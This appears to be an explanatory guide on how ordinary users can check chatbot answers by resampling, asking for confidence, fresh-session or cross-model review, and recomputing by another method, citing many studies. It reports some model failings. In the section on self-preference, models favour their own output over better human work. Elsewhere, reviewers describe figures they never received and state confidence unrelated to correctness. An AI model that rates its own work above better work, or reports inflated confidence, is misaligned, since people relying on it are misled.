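These results depend on the assumed mix of errors, which varies between models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested several reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions. Its five answers all matched on about 962 questions, and at most 10 of those (1%) were wrong. On the other 75, the first answer was wrong on at least 18 (24%). A first answer was therefore about nine times as likely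 to be wrong when the five answers didn't all match as it was overall, although most of the first answers to those 75 questions may still have been right.

Taking the most common of the five answers corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 first-answer errors and about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but only about a fifth of those made by QwQ-32B, an open model. Ku nevertheless describes the errors of the strongest models as deterministic.

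Repeating a question reveals much less on other tasks. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, a 2026 comparison of models on legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash received the same request twelve times for each of 30 items and gave twelve identical answers for each, so repetition could not have exposed any of its errors. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) asked a Gemini model about video clips three times and took the majority answer. This scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% for a single plain request, because the runs shared misreadings, such as counting one person twice when they appeared in two shots.

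### Errors that come back every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for self-consistent errors by comparing a model's most probable answer to a question with 15 more randomly sampled answers. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

Researchers tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but asking again catches a smaller share of them.

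Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separated right answers from each kind of error in four models. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and self-consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. Scores can fall below chance (0.5) because some right answers vary more than these wrong ones. A weak overseer with access to the model's internals could do better with classifiers trained on its internal activity, which scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the test questions resembled the training questions.

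The models in that study are no longer current, and most leading models now reason before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested what reasoning changes by running two Qwen3 models with the feature on and off, eight times per question. The study measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the eight answers are wrong, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the measure is:

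C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if three of five wrong answers give one value and the other two give another, C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, average C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on open mathematics questions and from 0.65 to 0.77 on four-option science questions.

But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions that the models answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. The mistakes that remain with a reasoning model are more likely to be the same in every session. In Tran's test, which used no random sampling, starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 persistent errors.

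### How well agreement predicts accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), the largest study of repeated questioning, analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. Ding calculated the rank correlation between how often the answers to a question agreed and whether the most common answer was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering. The results ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement was always a weak or moderate sign that the most common answer was right.

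The full-size GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation. On 77% of the science entries, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those entries. Its error rate across all the science entries was 52%, so trusting only the high-agreement answers was hardly better than trusting all of them. Low agreement was still a warning, because its answers to the remaining entries must have been wrong about 65% of the time.

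The 48% figure is approximate. Participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which release of the model they used. Althoubi also gives this as a reason for caution. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known release and found the same high agreement and 48% accuracy. Some questions seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make the model look less accurate than it is.

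Some of the agreement was also on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the mid-sized version, GPT-4.1 mini, fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of the questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Shuffling made no significant difference to the reasoning models in Ku's test. Even so, it is safer to change the order of the options between sessions, or to ask the question without them.

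GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and is well out of date. Ding also tested three newer Claude models on the 48 science questions, with ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 42% overall. Agreement was more useful with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions and 37% overall. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that the most consistent model is not necessarily the one whose consistency best indicates a correct answer.

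Althoubi's results are more encouraging. With reasoning on, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.83 across four other sets. These results differ from Ding's partly because of the questions. On a four-option test, some right answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output can distinguish them from wrong guesses. Gemma-3-12B answered 39% of the science questions correctly, and Althoubi estimates that 53% of those correct answers were luck. That limits any measure based on the model's output to an AUROC of 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605. Most people ask chatbots open questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely and wrong guesses can differ in more ways.

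Disagreement between the answers is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak reassurance, particularly on hard specialist questions. Asking many more times is unlikely to change that. Ali found that two other large models flagged one small model's errors better than 100 of the small model's own answers did.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A quicker check is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100. The user should include this request in the original question, because asking about confidence afterward may lead the model to change its answer, as "Are you sure?" can.

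*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares this with resampling in three open reasoning models. It also tests a combined score, the average of the agreement rate and the mean confidence of the answers that agreed. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance. Law is also part of the humanities average.

| Subject | Confidence, one answer | Agreement, two answers | Agreement, eight answers | Both, two answers |
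|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 70.6 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| Sciences | 73.8 | 66.6 | 75.5 | 80.2 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 74.9 |
| Law | 57.4 | 61.4 | 66.8 | 65.4 |

On average, the confidence a model stated in a single answer was more informative than comparing two answers. Using both stated confidence and agreement between two answers was more informative than comparing eight answers without stated confidence. In law, however, the models' stated confidence was little better than chance, and comparing eight answers worked slightly better than the combination.

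Agreement between repeated answers can also be a better guide than stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found that agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence in small Qwen2.5 models, which do not have a separate reasoning phase. These models gave a confidence of at least 90 in about 87% of 15,000 replies. When offered a point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing, they passed on 27% of those same questions. Their confidence on a numerical scale also had almost no correlation with their confidence in words such as "certain" or "mostly guessing". Ding found that agreement did slightly better in GPT-4.1 mini, but on only 50 science questions, which is too few to settle the matter.

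The results may be mixed partly because stated confidence also reflects how willing a model is to commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, confidence was more closely related to whether the model would later commit to the answer or decline to give it than to whether the answer was right.

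Confidence ratings also mean different things in different products. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or above for almost all its answers, so the ratings hardly distinguished between them. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. In one test condition, it was right on 95% of the answers it rated at 90 or above and 65% of those it rated from 80 to 89, although the second group had only 20 answers.

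*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to identify who had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time and stated an average confidence of 17.5%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time and stated an average of 43%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, on a task about judging authors' ages, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models did not always state their confidence more accurately.

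A low number is still worth taking seriously, especially from a model that usually gives high ones. A high number adds little unless the user has already seen how often that model is right when it gives one. For the tenant, even both signals together would leave considerable doubt. On the law questions that Del and colleagues used, combining eight answers with stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 68% of the time.

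## Having another session or another model review the answer

In a review, a new session receives the finished answer to the tenant's notice question and looks for mistakes in it. This differs from asking the question again in a new chat, where the session never sees the first answer.

Reviewing suits long answers. If a chatbot drafts a four-page letter to a landlord, asking again produces another letter that differs in dozens of harmless ways, whereas a reviewer can point to the paragraph with the wrong deadline. But the reviewer reads the first answer before working out its own, and models tend to repeat a wrong answer already in the context. For a short answer such as "two months", asking the question again in a new session is safer.

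### Why the original conversation may get in the way

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives several reasons to ask for a review in a new session, even though asking in the same chat is simplest. The first answer pulls later judgements towards it. Models also tend to rate their own text above comparable text from elsewhere. Finally, models handle long contexts less reliably, and a working session can grow to more than 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), compared with about 5,000 for the finished document.

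Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters where a mistake appears. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, kept everything else the same, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

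On average, 14 open models without a reasoning feature failed to correct roughly two-thirds of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the user's message. Some of these errors were as simple as a sum that was off by one. The average blind spot was 64.5%. A model would have this blind spot if it recovered 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 28.4% of the time when it was in its own reply (1 − 0.284/0.80).

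Tsui attributes this blind spot to training. Most of the instruction-tuning examples Tsui examined contain no corrections, because people prefer to write and read polished replies. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, whose training examples contain many corrections, had a small blind spot or none. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so having them review their work in a new session probably helps less.

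The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When models were shown their own real mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an answer to a new chat helps when the model has the knowledge to spot an error but missed it, but it doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Fresh reviews compared with self-reviews

Song tested the idea on 30 complete documents, a mix of programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean. Each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed each document three times under each of four conditions.

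Song scored each review by precision, the share of its findings that matched a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors it found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything or by reporting one safe finding. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the rows below don't fit the formula exactly.

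| Type of review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, document only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, document and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh review did better than a second review in the same session, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). The fresh review did only 1.5 points better than a single review in the same session. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26).

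The first version of the study also claimed a clear advantage over the single self-review, but Song withdrew that claim after checking the records. The original tests had used only the first of three runs, in which fresh review scored 37.2%; in the other two it scored 25.0% and 23.7%. In one of the self-review runs, the model had transcribed its findings into files and no raw output was kept. The script that created the files contained 92% of that run's descriptions word for word. Song could not confirm that they came from real reviews and excluded the run. With it included, fresh review would still have scored significantly higher.

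The remaining runs have no raw output either, so Song calls them unverified. Many of the fresh reviews were also in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. The software that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords, which may have lowered the score for fresh review.

Even if the figures are right, they probably overstate how well the method works. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors itself, so it had the knowledge to recognise them. A self-consistent error still looks right to the model in a new session.

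A review can also miss invented details. Song had AI sessions check a draft of the paper. The first session found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that contradicted the tables. Only a later session, told to focus on the references, found wrong or made-up author names in 7 of the 15 entries.

### What a reviewer misses without the conversation

A new session that receives only the answer cannot detect that it ignores something the user said earlier. For example, if a tenant mentioned sharing the flat with the landlord but the answer describes the rules for tenants who live alone, the new session may find nothing wrong with it.

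*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured this effect. It is named after a method, released by Google as a tool for software developers, in which a long conversation (the elephant) produces a design and new sessions with no memory of that conversation (the goldfish) review it. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and wrote a conversation to go with each document. The reviewers compared in the table were all new sessions of a Claude Opus model. Some received only the document, and the others also received the conversation, presented as their own earlier exchange.

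| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document only |
|---|---|---|
| A decision from the conversation is missing | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document is wrong or inconsistent in itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% results from the study's design, because Farrag kept only contradictions that a reader of the document could not detect. In one, the user asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds and the document said five minutes. The result for missing decisions is more informative. A reviewer can sometimes infer that something is absent, but all three document-only reviews missed the same 43 of the 141 omissions, so repeating the review would not have exposed them.

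In the last row, reviewers who had the conversation found visible defects as often as those who didn't, which suggests that having it doesn't spoil a reviewer's judgement. In a smaller test, conversations of about 10,000 words also made little difference. But the reviewers had not really written the documents, and the conversations were tidier than most real ones, so a long, muddled conversation could still do harm.

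Farrag's reviewers found 88% of the visible defects, while Song's found 27% of all planted errors. The two studies used different documents and errors, and Farrag used AI judges to compare meanings, whereas Song used software that matched keywords and line numbers. Neither figure reliably estimates how much a review would catch in an everyday answer.

The practical solution for an ordinary user is to give the reviewer the original question and every relevant fact, but leave out the discussion, the doubts and any preferred answer. Song's reviewers did slightly worse when they received the original request, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

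### Using a different model

A new session of the same model has the same training, so it may share the error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models from other companies as reviewers on the same 30 documents as the earlier reviews, bringing the total to 900 sessions.

Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). Claude found 56 of these and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Neither found the other 65.

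The mixed pair may have found more errors because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many planted errors as the two Claude reviews together. On the documents where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song therefore could not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one. The advantage also depends on which runs are paired. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

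Other results suggest that the reviewer's strength matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored an F1 of 24.0% to 27.0%, no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

Some evidence suggests that using a different model also helps. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of their correct findings on average, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. Which model did best depended on the material. Claude did best on programs, but all the outside models did better than Claude on tutorials. All the models had trouble finding omissions. GPT-5.4 caught 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing elements, so a second model may well overlook the missing kidney warning in the painkiller answer.

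Song also looked for the effect in published results from an older test, which contained 649 wrong answers and 251 right ones. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by another model raised the share of errors caught by 0.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where the other model caught more errors, it also raised more false alarms, so a second model can seem better at finding errors simply because it flags more answers as wrong.

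### How often two models share an error

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

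Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

The two figures measure different things. Whether a second model exposes an error depends on two probabilities:

chance that the second model repeats the error = chance that it is also wrong × chance that it gives the same wrong answer if it is wrong

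Kim and colleagues measured only the last part, because they started with questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues started with questions that one model got wrong. The 9.6% therefore excludes cases where the other model was right, made a different mistake, or made the same mistake only some of the time.

For the same two models, one measure of shared errors can give 60% and another 10%. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors and a second model is wrong on 40 of those questions. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 24 of the 40, the two agree on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If it gives that answer every time on only 10 of the 24, the method of Tan and colleagues counts 10 of the original 100 errors, or 10%. The type of question also matters, since a multiple-choice question allows far fewer wrong answers than a free-text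 one.

A second model helps a user much more if it rarely repeats the first model's errors. In the earlier example of asking a question again in four new sessions, 774 answers passed, and about 41 of them were wrong. Suppose the user now asks a second model and keeps only the answers it also gives. If the second model confirms 90% of the right answers and repeats 10% of the wrong ones, about 4 of the remaining 664 are wrong, or 0.6%. If it repeats half of the wrong ones, about 20 of 680 are wrong, or 3%. In both cases, the user has to look further into about 73 right answers that the second model did not confirm.

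The lower figure is probably too optimistic for the leading chatbots. It comes from one pair of older models, the second five times the size of the first. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both usually chose it consistently, so these were not random errors. But the sample was very small, and some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

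A user also can't easily pick out an independent model by reading its answers. Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning shared failures about as often as the pairs whose answers differed least.

A weak second model creates the opposite problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it shared some of their mistakes. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever it got the question wrong. When a weak model disagrees with a strong model's answer, the weak model may well be wrong.

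### Preference for their own work

A reviewer can also approve a bad answer because it resembles what the reviewer would have written, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. The clearest cases are those where a model prefers its own answer even though someone has established that the other is better.

The research group Epoch AI found such cases in November 2026 after testing six recent models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models preferred their own output to better human work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, so waiting for a better model is unlikely to solve the problem.

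Hiding who wrote an answer may make the review less biased. Song's first study cites *When identity skews debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), an experiment in which models debated their answers. Removing the labels that showed who had written each answer greatly reduced the bias linked to identity. A model may still favour a familiar style without labels, so a reviewer from another company is safer when you are choosing between two versions.

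### False alarms and how to word the request

Reviewers nearly always find something to criticise. Song's fresh reviews listed an average of 4.5 problems per document, and 1.4 of these matched a planted error. Farrag's document-only reviews listed 23, and more than 18 matched nothing planted. Some of the unmatched findings may be real defects, but a non-expert who receives 23 criticisms still has to sort them. Every document in Song's main experiment and in Farrag's contained planted errors, so neither experiment shows how often a reviewer would object to an error-free document.

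Urging the model to look harder can make this worse. In Song's second same-session review, the model was told that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it had not mentioned. Precision was 21.0%, compared with 26.2% for a single review, and recall was also lower. An earlier study that Song cites found that extra rounds of review raised false alarms by 62% without catching more errors.

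An ordinary request for a review can miss errors that a more specific one would catch. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) asked two open models to review research papers, some of which contained planted contradictions. With an ordinary request, the models caught 12.1% of the 145 errors. They caught 22.2% when the request also told them to check the numbers in the summary against the results, and the claims about figures against the figures. Alharbi did not count false alarms, so we don't know whether the more specific request also produced more of those. Both models are also much less capable than current ones.

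The models' overall verdicts were almost useless. The models gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 to every group of papers, including papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received.

A good request therefore names specific checks without suggesting that the answer is right or wrong. For example:

> Below are a question and an answer to it. The answer may or may not contain errors. Check each factual claim and calculation. Also check whether the parts of the answer agree with each other and whether the answer fits the facts given in the question. For each problem, quote the passage, explain what is wrong, and say how someone could confirm it. Separately, list anything missing from the answer that would change what the reader should do. If you find no problems, say so.

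The list of checks resembles Song's, and the instruction to compare parts of the text follows Alharbi, but neither tested this exact wording. The request leaves out who wrote the answer and what the user thinks of it. Asking a reviewer to "Find the mistakes in this" implies that there are some, and asking "Please confirm that this is correct" invites agreement.

The number of problems a reviewer lists is a poor measure of the answer's quality, and labels such as "critical" are only a rough guide to which problems are real. In Song's second study, the outside models attached a "major" or "critical" label to 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms. By an automatic count, about 9% of the false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer whose training ended before a change in tenancy law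 might likewise "correct" a notice period that is now right.

Each criticism therefore needs testing too. If the reviewer objects that the notice period is one month, the tenant can ask another new session how long the notice period is, without mentioning the objection. Taking the criticism back to the first chat is a poor way to settle it, because a model can abandon a right answer when a user pastes in another model's faulty reasoning.

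## Reaching the result by a different route

A borrower asks a chatbot for the monthly payment on a loan of 200,000 at 4% a year over 30 years, and it answers 954.83. If the chatbot used a wrong formula, it may use the same one in new sessions, and a reviewer who reads the working may accept it. The borrower can instead calculate the payment another way, for example by following the debt month by month, and compare the two results at the end. This method, called independent rederivation, can expose errors that asking again would miss, but only if the second calculation really is different.

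### Keeping the two routes apart

1. Ask the question in a fresh context, leaving out the first answer.
2. Ask for a different method. "Don't use the loan formula; work out the balance month by month" changes the method, while "think carefully" does not.
3. Wait until the second result is complete before comparing it with the first.
4. If the results differ, check that both use the same units, dates and definitions.

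*PHYRD* (2026), a set of test problems drawn from research in theoretical physics, checks its questions in a similar way. A solver receives only the problem statement, and reviewers then compare its attempt with the reference solution. If the two disagree, the solver may have made a mistake, the question may be ambiguous, or the reference may be wrong. Similarly, an ordinary user who gets two different results can't tell from the mismatch alone which one to keep.

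When an answer and the source used to check it define a quantity differently, the check can flag many correct answers as wrong. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with a database of materials. For the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, the comparison flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 of them were correct laboratory values. The database held values from a theoretical calculation known to come out too low.

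### Why a new method exposes different errors

When a model answers the same question many times, its reasoning often varies only in wording. Elaborate ways of choosing among those answers don't seem to work better than taking the most common one. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of selection method, question set and model, and found no clear improvement in any of them.

Different methods can produce different mistakes. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had five models solve problems both in words and by writing a program, which a computer then ran. When solving a problem in words, a model may miscalculate 53 − 35 as 8. A program will do the subtraction correctly, but the model may have written it to divide where the problem called for a remainder. These two mistakes are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, so agreement between the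 methods is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two solutions in words.

A majority vote over 40 answers was right 84.6% of the time with words alone, 82.9% with programs alone and up to 85.7% with an equal mix. The gain in accuracy was small, but the mix needed far fewer answers. In 78.6% of cases, the first solution in words matched the first program, and stopping there barely lowered accuracy. Saparkhan and colleagues also report that a matching answer was "safe" at least 99% of the time. They counted an answer as safe if it was right or if all 40 samples together would also have got the question wrong, so the 99% is not the share of matching answers that were right.

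Tax calculations give a more direct comparison. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave models 100 invented cases and an edited part of the US tax code. A model either calculated the tax directly or translated the rules and facts into a program. The researchers accepted an answer only if two attempts agreed to the dollar. The table compares pairs of direct calculations with pairs made up of one direct calculation and one program.

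| Model | Wrong with one calculation | Two calculations agree: right / wrong | Share wrong | Calculation and program agree: right / wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 | 73 / 9 | 11% | 46 / 6 | 12% |
| o3 | 44 | 41 / 17 | 29% | 52 / 10 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26 | 66 / 12 | 15% | 34 / 3 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 42 / 13 | 24% | 27 / 6 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 16 / 15 | 48% | 7 / 4 | 36% |

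Changing the method made an accepted answer more reliable for four of the five models, but not for GPT-5. It also left GPT-5 with 48 cases unanswered, compared with 18 for two calculations, partly because 34 of its programs produced no usable result. The counts are small and the models are no longer current, so the general pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

The second route was much more reliable when less of it depended on the model. In another version of the test, people had already translated the tax rules into a program, and the model translated only the facts of each case, with five similar cases as examples. GPT-4.1's direct calculation matched this program's result in 47 cases, and it was right in all of them.

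### When both routes are wrong

Two methods can still agree on a wrong answer if they start from the same misunderstanding. Saparkhan and colleagues found that in such cases the model had usually misread the problem in the same way both times. In one case, both solutions had correct arithmetic but treated the year a business broke even as its first profitable year. Wrong inputs have the same effect. If the borrower types 4% but the contract rate is 4.4%, every correct method will give the same wrong payment.

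The user can often catch these mistakes without any expertise, because they know their own situation and what they meant to ask. Before comparing results, they can ask each session to list the facts it used and say in one sentence what it worked out.

Hiding the first answer also achieves little if the model solves the same problem in the same way. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers asked it again without showing it that answer. In 79.0% of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. The model still had the same image and probably misread it in the same way.

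Jin and colleagues had some success with a narrower question. They identified a visible detail that would distinguish the first answer from a rival one, then asked a new session to report only that detail. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

Comparing an answer with a result that someone has already established is a more reliable check. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) describes solving research problems with Claude after taking a single university course in multivariable calculus. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code, while Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations and insisted on checks. Padhi's main rule was to compare each result with an independently known value. A second derivation that shared the first one's assumptions did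 not count.

For one problem, Claude had built a chain of five steps and checked each against the step before. A 20-line script then compared the end of the chain with seven values that had not been used to build it, and all seven matched. Padhi also tried new software on solved problems before using it on open ones, and found that one library failed on the examples in its own manual. Sometimes Padhi ran a version of a calculation that should fail, to make sure the check could catch it. A borrower can test a loan spreadsheet in the same way, by first entering a loan whose payment a bank has already stated and then entering a payment that is clearly too low.

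### Why checking can be easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. A non-expert can check an answer to this kind of problem without being able to find it themselves.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a famous example in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two of them, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying the paired numbers and adding up the results. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a program says that A times B equals C. Freivalds' test works like this:

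1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r. This gives Cr.
4. If the two lists differ anywhere, C is wrong. If they match, repeat with new coin tosses.

Multiplying an n-by-n table by a list takes n² multiplications. Each round does this three times, so it takes 3n². With 1,000 rows and columns, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

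For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The program returns a product C with the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13), but the last number should be 12. If the coin tosses give r = (1, 1), then Br = (2, 4) and A(Br) = (10, 22), while Cr = (10, 23). The lists differ, so the test catches the error. If the tosses give r = (1, 0), both lists are (4, 10) and the test misses the error, because the column of C that contains it is multiplied by zero.

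A wrong product passes a single round at most half the time. The table D = AB − C holds the differences between the true product and the claimed one, so if C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't zero. Multiplying the row containing d by r gives d·x + s, where x is the coin toss that lines up with d, and s depends only on the other tosses. Whatever s is, d·x + s can't be zero both when x = 0 and when x = 1, so at least one of these two equally likely values exposes the error.

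Each round uses new tosses, so k rounds miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. With exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes. The guarantee holds whatever caused the error, as long as the coins are tossed after the program's answer is fixed. A second language model offers no such guarantee. But Freivalds' test doesn't check whether A and B were the right tables to multiply.

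In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests, called program checking. A checker tests a program's answer to one particular question, and it can run the same untrusted program on further questions. Suppose the program's answer is that two networks have different structures, so that no relabelling could turn one into the other. The checker picks one of the networks by a hidden coin toss, shuffles its labels and has the program identify which network it came from. If the networks really differ, a correct program will always get this right. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no clue to its origin, so the program will be right only half the time.

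A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by supplying evidence with each answer. Suppose you ask whether guests can be seated at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. The evidence for a yes is a seating plan, and the evidence for a no is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The simplest ring is three people who have all quarrelled with one another. Anyone who knows about the quarrels can check either one without knowing how the algorithm found it.

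A user can also ask a chatbot for this kind of evidence, preferably after it has solved the problem. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on school mathematics. A model trained only to be correct got 57.0% of the answers right, while one trained to be both correct and easy to check got 22.3%. When a separate model rewrote the first model's solutions to make them easier to check, accuracy was 56.9%. The models are old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

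Language models may also find it easier to judge a particular objection than to find the error themselves. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses this idea in OSVerify, a system in which one step proposes possible errors and another judges them one at a time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds, as a related reason for the design, that models unable to locate a mistake can often correct it once they know where it is.

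### Checking the loan payment

The borrower can test the 954.83 without knowing the loan formula. A sensible start is to find limits that the payment must fall between.

At 4% a year, interest in the first month is 200,000 × 0.04 / 12 = 666.67. If the borrower paid only that much, the debt would never shrink, so the payment must be higher. Repaying the 200,000 in 360 equal parts would take 555.56 a month, and adding the first month's interest makes 1,222.22. Paying this much every month would clear the debt early, because the interest falls as the debt does. The right payment must therefore lie between 666.67 and 1,222.22.

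These limits catch large errors. A chatbot that treated 4% as the monthly rate would give a payment of about 8,000. But 900 and 1,000 both fall within the limits, so the borrower needs a more precise test.

They can get one by putting the answer back into the loan. In a spreadsheet, enter 200,000 in cell A1 and this formula in A2:

=A1*(1+0.04/12)-954.83

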